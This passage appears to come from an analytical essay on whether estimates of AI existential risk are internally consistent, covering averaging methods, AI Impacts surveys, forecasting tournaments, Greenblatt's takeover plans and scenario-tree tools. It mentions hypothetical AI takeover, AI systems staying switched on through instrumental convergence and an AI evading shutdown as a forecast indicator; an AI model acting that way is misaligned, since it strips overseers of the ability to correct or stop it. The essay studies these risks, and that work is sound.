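### Which average is the risk?

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. The difference mattered for the contest because Bates describes the fund as treating any figure below 7% or above 35% as a major change in its view. Of the two figures, only 9.7% falls within that range.

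The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when estimates suggest there should be many. Bates explains it with an example from Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin to decide between ten billion civilisations and none, the average is five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising because it has a 50% chance. The average number of civilisations is therefore a poor guide to the chance that there are none.

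Critics of the essay replied that this doesn't carry over to AI risk, where the averaged quantities are already probabilities. The law of total probability then requires the arithmetic mean. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip is 18%.

The essay's own results have this problem. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, such worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is more than the essay's 1.6%.

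Betting on the geometric mean would also lose money. Suppose an event's chance of happening is either 1% or 49%, with the two equally likely to be right. The arithmetic mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%. A bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't is worth taking at any probability above 20%. Here it gains $5 on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would turn it down.

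Another complaint is that extreme answers have too much influence. A single 0% would make the geometric mean zero whatever everyone else said, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. Less extreme low answers still have a strong effect. Leaving out the lowest tenth of the answers raised the simulation's geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds say it has a good record at combining different people's forecasts. The arithmetic mean can give a lone pessimist too much weight, since one person in ten who says 90% keeps the average at 9% or more, however low the other estimates are. This is a reasonable argument for using the geometric mean to combine the 42 respondents' direct estimates, but those average 23.2%. It doesn't justify using the geometric mean on the simulated results if those results represent worlds we might be living in.

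### Shuffling people's answers

The simulation also assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose a survey has two respondents, one who gives 10% for each of six steps and one who gives 99% for each. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead pick each step's answer at random from the two respondents, the average falls to 2.6%, because only one chain in 64 takes all six answers from the respondent who gave 99%.

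Real respondents are less extreme, but the effect is still large. Multiplying each person's own answers together removes the shuffling and changes nothing else.

| | Answers shuffled between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |

Shuffling lowers the arithmetic mean by almost half. Whether that is a fault depends on why each person's answers tend to be high or low together. If someone gives high answers throughout because they are gloomy by temperament, mixing their answers with other people's might remove a bias. If they do so because they think AI will be hard to control, which makes every later step more likely, shuffling throws away part of their argument. The arithmetic mean of the shuffled results is roughly the product of the arithmetic means of the six steps, so it can be estimated without a simulation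 and has the same flaw as the 25% for Dev and Elsa.

Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. A spread can matter for practical decisions. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and a builder says the chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for all others. The owner should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. Until then, the risk is still 10%, which implies about an 18% chance that the bad electrician wired the house.

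But the survey measured how much people disagree, not how much the risk varies between possible worlds. Suppose two people both put the risk at 50%. One thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. The other thinks the outcome depends on a political accident in 2040 that could go either way. Only the first believes there is a good chance that we live in a low-risk world, but both would give the same answer to a survey that collects a single probability from each person.

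## Do surveys and forecasting tournaments give consistent answers?

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analyse the 2,778 responses to the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about catastrophe in several ways, so the answers can be checked against one another. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

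### One question, three wordings

Each respondent got one of three extinction questions at random. Nearly all of them also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

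| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

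A catastrophe that happens because humans can't control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than AI-caused catastrophe overall. But the narrower question, about inability to control AI, drew the higher median, 10% compared with 5%. The medians were the same in 2022, though only about 150 people answered each version that year.

No respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But since the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have had similar views. If everyone would have given the narrower event a probability no higher than the wider one, its mean should have been no higher either, except by chance. The narrower event's mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. If the wording made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. So some researchers would probably give the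 narrower event a higher probability than the wider one if they saw the two questions separately. The survey doesn't show which researchers would do this, and they might well correct themselves if they saw both questions together.

The medians overstate the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a four-point difference in the share who gave at least 10% (47% for the wider event and 51% for the narrower one) was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The residual is 0.75 using the medians but only 0.22 using the means.

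Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Some people may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI. That conditional probability can be higher than the overall risk without contradicting it.

The estimates for the 100-year question are no higher than those for the question with no deadline, as consistency requires. The mean is slightly lower, and the median is the same.

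AI Impacts compares answers across question wordings, arguing that if the median is 5% for a catastrophe within 100 years, the median for a catastrophe at any time should be at least 5%. This holds if respondents are consistent and randomly assigned to wordings. But by the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for AI catastrophe in general, and respondents asked the general question gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts claims only "at least 5%", which all the wordings support, and it lists experts' inconsistency across wordings among the survey's main weaknesses.

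### A gap that the medians hide

The last row of the table matches the others less closely in its mean than in its median. Its median is also 5%, but its mean is 9%, while the mean across the three extinction questions is about 16.6%. Almost everyone answered both types of question, so the gap between the means is roughly the average gap between each person's own answers. On average, respondents' estimates for extinction or disempowerment were about 7.5 points higher than their estimates for an extremely bad outcome.

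Extinction can hardly be more likely than an extremely bad outcome. Only the question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that HLMI will exist. But that difference could explain the gap only for someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if HLMI never arrives, and few people can believe that.

A better explanation is that some respondents don't see disempowerment as extremely bad. They may have counted it under "on balance bad", which got a mean probability of 18%. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may also have lowered the figure, since people tend to give an event a lower probability when its alternatives are listed. We can't tell from the means how much of the gap comes from these two effects and how much from real contradictions.

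The two measures also diverged between 2022 and 2023. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the means for the two extinction questions asked in both years changed by about a percentage point or less. Quoting only one of these questions could therefore suggest either that researchers had become less worried or that their views had barely changed.

### What the researchers expect of takeoff

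AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full wording of three questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Each respondent got at most one of them. Two asked for probabilities, assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist.

| What happens after HLMI | Median for within 2 years | Median for within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
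| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

For the remaining question, respondents rated how likely it was that the following argument is broadly correct: AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance", or 41% to 60%. This fits the first row, since five years lies between two and thirty, and about 50% lies between 20% and 80%. But this is an easy test, because almost any middling answer would have passed.

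These forecasts can also be compared with the question about extremely bad outcomes, which makes the same assumption. Someone who gave the median answers of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 10% for vastly superhuman machines within two years could consistently put the chance of an extremely bad outcome in such a fast takeoff at up to 50%. If they gave a 20% chance to a tenfold speed-up within two years, the limit for that scenario would be 25%. The survey didn't ask how dangerous a fast takeoff would be, so no respondent's answers could break these limits.

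The forecast dates are much less consistent. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance that HLMI will be feasible by 2047. A different group of respondents was asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reaches 50% only in 2116. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation shouldn't come later. All three published surveys show a gap of more than 60 years between the two dates.

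Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and labour got different answers, but the two questions were set up differently. The one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the one about labour first took them through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question about tasks also affected the answers. When people were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability, their 50% date was 17 years away, while it was 34 years away for those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year.

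The choice of forecast matters when converting a conditional risk into the risk by a given date. If HLMI carries a 5% risk of immediate catastrophe, and there is no risk without it, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 means a 2.5% chance of catastrophe by then. Under the forecast for full automation, the chance doesn't reach 2.5% until 2116.

Some survey respondents definitely contradicted themselves. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 206 people, about 7% of those who answered questions about dates, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later. The survey team excluded these answers, about 3% of the total, from the published forecasts. They also excluded answers from 67 people who seemed to have misunderstood the question and divided 100% among the dates.

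### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In the February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The 59 respondents, who included leaders of AI safety organisations, gave answers from 5% to 95%, and nine said 70% or more.

The question didn't mention AI, so it can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts questions. One attendee said most of their estimate for full extinction came from the effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant risk, though it might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even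 without humans like today's. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different answers.

The attendees also estimated the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Someone who held both median views, a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% risk by 2100, could consistently put the risk given AGI by 2033 at up to 50%.

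The attendees were far from a random sample, since most had already chosen to devote their careers to existential risk. One critic complained that the organisers had selected people partly for their shared outlook. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an even more worried group, the audience at a Harvard event. It adapted its question from AI Impacts' first extinction question, but the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers.

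| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

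The figures in the table don't contradict each other, even though the top one is less than a hundredth of the bottom one. They come from different people, who answered up to four years apart and weren't all asked about the same event. The Harvard audience also chose from ranges, and their question had the word "unimpeded" added in brackets.

### Shlegeris's 35%

In the online discussion of the summit survey, a commenter asked Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, for the probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave a probability of about 35% for AI takeover in that period, and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover leads to extinction at about 25%.

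Multiplying gives

0.35 × 25% ≈ 9%

This is the chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction. It is too high as an answer to the commenter's question, because Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for the extinction. Asked about timing, he said he imagined most of the deaths coming within a few years, but that full extinction might take considerably longer. If extinction came within the ten years in half of these cases, the answer would be about 4%.

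Shlegeris also called takeover the main reason he expects massive numbers of deaths in the next decade, so other causes should add fairly little. His implied extinction figure is therefore probably below Hubinger's "more than 10%" for the same length of time, although 35% sounds far more alarming.

### Surveys that ask for opinions

Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement, which limits what arithmetic can show. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. It found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

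Someone who puts the risk at 2% may consistently think that Yudkowsky overstates it enormously and that researchers should worry about it. At least 19% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These views are also compatible, since the respondents could be thinking of catastrophes caused by less advanced AI.

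Field found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Because these beliefs were correlated, if the experts had given probabilities for them, multiplying the group's averages would probably have given the wrong overall probability.

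Many of the experts were probably also giving first impressions, since 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the argument that Carlsmith split into six premises. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

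*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how likely they think a catastrophe is. One researcher might want a slowdown because of a 2% risk of extinction, while another who puts the risk at 20% might oppose a slowdown because they expect it to make things worse.

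### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who forecast dozens of questions and then tried to change one another's minds in teams. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it include these medians for events by 2100.

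| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction as any fall in population to below 5,000. Extinction is therefore a kind of catastrophe, and both groups gave it a lower probability. They also did so when asked about AI alone. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. The AI experts' probability for an AI catastrophe was several times the superforecasters', which puts it above their own 3% for extinction.

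Taken as one person's views, the superforecasters' medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Their medians for nuclear risk, which include a 4% chance of catastrophe, imply that only about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would. The difference makes sense if the superforecasters thought an AI system might deliberately hunt down survivors.

The median forecasts are also consistent across deadlines, with later deadlines getting higher probabilities. The superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI rises from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Among the fifth of experts who best predicted other participants' answers, the median rises from 0.0003% by 2030 to 0.08% by 2050.

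In both groups, the estimates for separate causes add up to no more than the estimate for total extinction risk. The superforecasters' estimates for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens (0.01%) sum to 0.46%, compared with 1% for extinction from any cause. A single person with these estimates would have to attribute more than half of the risk to something else. Natural disasters couldn't account for the rest, because the superforecasters thought they were even less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

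Medians needn't add up, so the half of the total that the named causes don't account for may not reflect any forecaster's view. But that explanation is more plausible when people worry about different causes, and in the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If the forecasters ranked in the same order on every question, and each person's estimates added up, the medians would add up exactly. So some forecasters may have had other dangers in mind, or have given a total without adding up its parts.

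The experts' figures are harder to check because each cause's figure comes from a different group of specialists. The 3% for AI comes from AI experts, while the nuclear and biology experts gave AI a median of 2%. The groups were also small, and Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median. The ends of that interval are 3.1 apart in log-odds, so chance differences in who took part could produce a larger gap than most of the residuals calculated so far.

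### Does AGI make extinction more likely?

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070. The median among superforecasters who took part in this follow-up was 1%. The institute compared this with the same group's median of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction and concluded that assuming AGI more than quadruples their estimate.

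If one person held both the 0.225% and the 1% estimates, they could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, which is the first estimate divided by the second. For the AI experts in the follow-up, whose median rose from 2% to 6%, the limit would be 33%. One reader was surprised that the participants thought AGI was so far away.

However, the follow-up question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. If the question is taken literally, the superforecasters' 1% should be compared with their 1% for extinction from any cause, which implies that AGI makes no difference to the risk. The experts' answers imply the same, since their median was 6% both for extinction from any cause and for extinction given AGI. Very few of them can have believed that, and it is more likely that many participants assumed the question was about extinction caused by AI, in which case the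 institute's comparison is the right one. The apparent contradiction comes from the question's incomplete wording and from comparing medians from different sets of people.

### Low effort and lottery odds

The medians can pass all these tests even if many individual forecasters fail them. One participant remembered a shocking number of bad answers, including some that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. A member of that participant's team estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. If a tenth of forecasters answered this carelessly, the medians would hardly change, so their steady rise from 2030 to 2100 is weak evidence of how carefully each person thought.

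Another participant, whom the organisers counted as a superforecaster though he didn't consider himself one, said that only about a third of his team joined the discussion. Others described the work as exhausting. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and then waiting, usually more than a week, for teammates' feedback. By then he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

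In a separate survey of college graduates, the institute found a wording effect far larger than any other gap in this field. When it asked for the probability of AI-caused extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by 13.6 in log-odds. Different people answered each version, but nobody could sensibly hold both views.

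An employee of the institute thought the tournament's forecasters would be less affected, since the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. AI Impacts doubts that people who answered 5% in its own survey meant a tiny number, because someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would have put 0% or 1%. It also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't. These replies are reasonable, but neither the tournament's forecasters nor the surveyed researchers have taken the same test as the graduates.

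### The newer expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts on the future of AI. One of its questions describes scenarios for AI progress by 2030, including a "rapid" one. The institute's report at first gave 23% as the experts' probability of the rapid scenario, which looked like a scenario estimate that could be tested against a headline estimate.

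But the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, as a critic pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is then

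0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

Another expert might give the scenario a 27% chance and expect only 2% of the panel to choose it wrongly, which also comes to about 23%. If both experts put the overall risk of catastrophe at 4%, the first could consistently give rapid progress up to an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the second could give it only up to about 15%. To test their estimates, the institute would need to ask each expert how likely the rapid scenario is and how likely a catastrophe would be in that scenario.

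## How do forecasters reconcile scenario estimates with a headline number?

When a forecaster's scenario estimates don't match their headline number, they have to change at least one of the figures. A few forecasters have published enough of their working to show which numbers they changed and why.

### Weighting scenarios by their odds

Ryan Greenblatt has estimated the chance of an AI takeover and how many people one would kill. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five levels of effort, which differ in how much political will they need and how much time they gain for safety work.

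| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely, slow takeoff down and spend about ten years on safety |
| B | The US government secures one to three years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment |
| D | A small team inside the company works on the problem with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

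He puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. (The AI Futures Project's proposal is also called Plan A and also relies on international cooperation, but Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe is for that proposal, not for Greenblatt's.)

Greenblatt's implied total depends on how likely each plan is, but it has to lie between 7%, the takeover risk under Plan A, and 75%, the risk under Plan E. A headline estimate limits how likely the plans can be. If *e* is the chance of Plan E, the total is at least 0.75*e* + 0.07(1 − *e*), because every other plan carries at least a 7% risk. Someone who accepted these risks and put takeover at 35% overall could give Plan E at most a 41% chance.

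Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of AI takeover within ten years at 35%. Plan A would take about that long, so much of its risk could come later. Counting only the risk from Plan E raises the limit on that plan's probability to 47%. If Shlegeris thought Plan E was more likely than that, he would have to reject Greenblatt's 75% estimate of takeover risk under Plan E or expect some of those takeovers to happen after the ten years.

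Weighting shows how much of the headline number depends on politics. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total by 6.8 points, even if nobody has changed their mind about how hard alignment is. The weights also matter for deciding what to work on, because making a plan safer reduces the total only in proportion to the chance that people follow it. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer.

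The 7% is the risk in worlds where countries cooperate, and those worlds may differ in other ways, so the gap between 75% and 7% is not a reliable measure of the benefit of persuading governments to switch plans. If countries cooperate because their institutions are unusually competent, that competence would have made them safer under any plan. If they cooperate because of frightening accidents, alignment is probably harder than average in those worlds, and the benefit of switching could be larger than the gap.

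### Discounting a model's output

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts doom at about 50%, lists eleven claims, which he calls the Doom Train. He argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Liam Robins, a mathematics student, debated him in June 2025 and then assigned the claims probabilities. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) combined them into a total of about 31%, then cut that by more than nine-tenths. He has since revised the result several times.

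| Version | Model's total | Adjustment | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post, June 2025 | 30.6% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 2.76% |
| Updated post, June 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 3.38% |
| Second debate, July 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 8% |
| New post, August 2026 | 42.2% | 60% weight on superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

The latest model, in Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, works like this:

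1. There is a 95% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 99% chance that AI can then go far beyond human intelligence, which makes 94%.
2. If so, the AI is dangerous if it can threaten people physically (99%), intelligence doesn't make it good (85%), it tries to conquer the universe (75%) and attempts to align it fail (80%). Together these come to 50.5%.
3. A dangerous AI leads to doom unless humans stop it (30%) or it spares them (1%), so doom follows 69% of the time.
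4. If the AI isn't dangerous, there is still a 20% chance that things go badly.

The total is 0.94 × (0.505 × 0.69 + 0.495 × 0.20), or about 42%.

The last step contributes 9.3 of the 42.2 percentage points. Robins's 20% for this step is what remains after he gives 80% to the claim that solving alignment will bring peace. But the model also applies the 20% to worlds where nobody needed to solve alignment because the AI was harmless or good to begin with, and those worlds account for 6.9 of the 9.3 points. Some of them could still end badly through misuse, but Robins doesn't estimate that separately. In 2025 he also described the 80% as the chance of a utopian future, so the remaining 20% could include futures that are neither utopian nor doomed.

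#### Were the discounts evidence?

Robins called his three multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds of the claim. Robins multiplied the probability instead. Applied to the odds, his factors would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%, not 3.38%. The mistake matters more for higher totals, since a commenter pointed out that the factors limited the answer to between 0% and 9%, even if the model made doom certain.

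Before writing the post, Robins already believed that P(doom) was between 1% and 5%. With his factors, any model total between 11% and 56% would have given a headline in that range, so the headline was almost guaranteed to agree with his earlier belief. In the debate published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira asked him for his intuitive figure, leaving the mathematics aside, and he said 3%. Robins acknowledged that this looked like motivated reasoning but thought the same three considerations had shaped his intuition all along.

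That could be true, but they also have to be good evidence:

- **Past predictions of doom have failed (0.75).** Shapira objected that people would observe that humanity had survived so far whether or not it was about to go extinct. Robins conceded that this wasn't a proper Bayes factor. The objection doesn't cover every failed prediction, though. He had also mentioned Malthusian famine and global totalitarianism, which would have left people alive to notice.
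- **Superforecasters think the risk is tiny (0.2).** Robins relied on a figure of 0.12% from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They had chosen the group that gave this figure for its scepticism, so it doesn't show what superforecasters in general think. The 2022 tournament's median of 0.38% for extinction would have been a better choice, and is still very low.
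- **AI developers and top officials don't seem worried (0.6).** A reader who worked in government replied that Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know about emerging risks. Another quoted Google's chief executive as saying the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

The factors could also overlap, since superforecasters may be unworried partly because developers and officials seem unworried. Shapira complained that anyone could choose a few more considerations and multiply the number back up.

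Some evidence suggests that Robins didn't simply choose his three factors to reach 3%. When Anthropic published an experiment on misaligned behaviour by AI agents, he cut his probability that AI will be aligned by default from 40% to 15%, left the factors unchanged and let the headline estimate rise. He also weakened the factors when Shapira argued against them, although his gut feeling stayed at about 5%. In 2026 he dropped two of the three and called his original discount a mistake. Still, the evidence for the factors was far too weak to justify dividing the model's total by eleven.

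#### Averaging with the superforecasters

In 2026 Robins kept only the superforecasters, and gave them a weight of 60% in an ordinary average:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The 0.88% is their median estimate, in a survey from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins still trusts superforecasters more than himself, but less than he used to. They are best at short-range questions that come up repeatedly. They gave only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

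With this method, the superforecasters' estimate hardly matters as long as it is low. The result would have been 16.9% if they had said 0%, and 18.3% with their figure of 2.4% for 2100. Averaging in log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%, close to Robins's gut feeling a year earlier. He mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically and admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. With the 2025 model and the new weights, the headline would have been 15.5%, so the choice of average makes far more difference than a year of news about AI.

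### Building a full tree

Robins's model has one main route to doom and a catch-all for everything else. A tree instead divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios and gives each one a probability and a risk of doom if it happens. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, put such a tree online for anyone to fill in. Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate* that the tree relies only on the rules of probability because the team wanted a structure that people with very different views could accept.

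The user chooses a danger and a time frame, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years. The tree then splits possible worlds with four questions:

1. Does AI make the danger worse?
2. If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
3. If it comes from a single AI, does that AI have an internal model of the danger? A simple missile-detection system that a government trusts to launch a retaliation doesn't.
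4. If it has one, does it expect the danger to come about?

Herrington gives an example in which two users, A and B, disagree about worlds where several AIs share the danger. A puts the risk in those worlds at 10% and B puts it at 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's overall estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points. Since the conditional risk would rise by 5 points, A must give such worlds a probability of 2.2/5, or 44%. If B adopted A's figure, B's overall estimate would fall by 2.4 points, so B must give them a probability of 2.4/5, or 48%.

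| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a world where several AIs share the danger | 44% | 48% |
| Catastrophe in such a world | 10% | 15% |
| Contribution to the total | 4.4 points | 7.2 points |

The branch accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the gap between A and B. If A accepted B's 15% risk of catastrophe within the branch, only 0.6 of those points would remain, so they disagree mostly about how dangerous this scenario is and much less about how likely it is. A scenario tree is most useful for locating disagreements like this, which forecasters can't do by comparing only their headline numbers.

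#### Do the scenarios exclude one another?

By definition, each future belongs to exactly one branch, because either most of the danger comes from one AI or it doesn't. But it can be hard to decide which branch a particular future belongs to. Suppose several companies' AI systems compete for power until one defeats the rest and takes over. One user might classify this as danger from a single AI and another as danger from several. The tool would then show a disagreement between two people who expect the same thing. If a user counted this future in both branches when estimating the risks, the total would be too high.

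The top split is harder still, because the post describes it in two different ways. One description separates worlds where AI makes catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't, and the other separates AI-caused catastrophes from all others. A natural pandemic could end civilisation in a world where AI had also made catastrophe more likely. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that AI makes catastrophe more likely, and that in those worlds AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and other causes add 2%. The correct entry is 12%. Someone who counted only AI-caused catastrophes would enter 10%, and their total would be 1.6 points too low. The team had several debates about how to define this split.

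Asking whether an AI "expects" the danger also requires a yes or no answer, even though expectation is a matter of degree. An AI that saw a 5% chance of disaster and went ahead anyway fits neither branch well.

Several readers thought the tree had the wrong questions. One wanted it to ask whether takeoff would be fast or slow, whether existing alignment techniques would keep working and whether governments would take the risk seriously. A user can still allow for takeoff speed, but only by averaging over it in their head. For example, A's 10% would be right if a quarter of the worlds in that branch had a fast takeoff and a 25% risk, and the rest had a slow takeoff and a 5% risk. The tree wouldn't record this breakdown, so it couldn't reveal a conflict between A's headline number and A's views on takeoff.

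Building the tree helped its designers notice that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the disaster. They came to think it much more likely than before that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause one by mistake.

Resetting the website sets every value to 50%, which gives a total of 50% before the user has entered any estimates. The website also offers ready-made worldviews for well-known people, but an AI generated these from their public statements and the people haven't endorsed them, so a contradiction in one isn't evidence that the person's own views are inconsistent. Users can also pin a number high up the tree. The estimates below it stay editable but no longer affect the total, so a user can keep a headline number that contradicts their scenario estimates.

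Another member of the same project rebuilt a risk tree dozens of times and found that arguments over probabilities often turned into arguments over definitions, such as what counts as a goal or whether an indifferent AI is misaligned. The first version had three conditions for existential harm: AI is capable enough, people can't stop it, and they can't recover. The last version multiplies the probabilities of three similar conditions: dangerous conditions in the world can change, AI is able to change them, and things get worse faster than people can correct them. The third probability is the hardest to estimate because it has to assume the other two conditions. The meaning of doom also changed, from an event to a trajectory that people can't get off. Someone who had entered a headline estimate for human extinction at the start could not have compared it with the final tree's result.

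### Asking what would change the forecast

Forecasters can also test a headline against things that will happen much sooner than a catastrophe. Take an indicator such as an AI system evading shutdown by 2030. The risk if it appears and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the headline. Suppose a forecaster's headline is 17%, the indicator has a 20% chance of appearing, and the risk would be 37% if it did. The risk if it doesn't appear must then be

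(17% − 0.2 × 37%) / 0.8 = 12%

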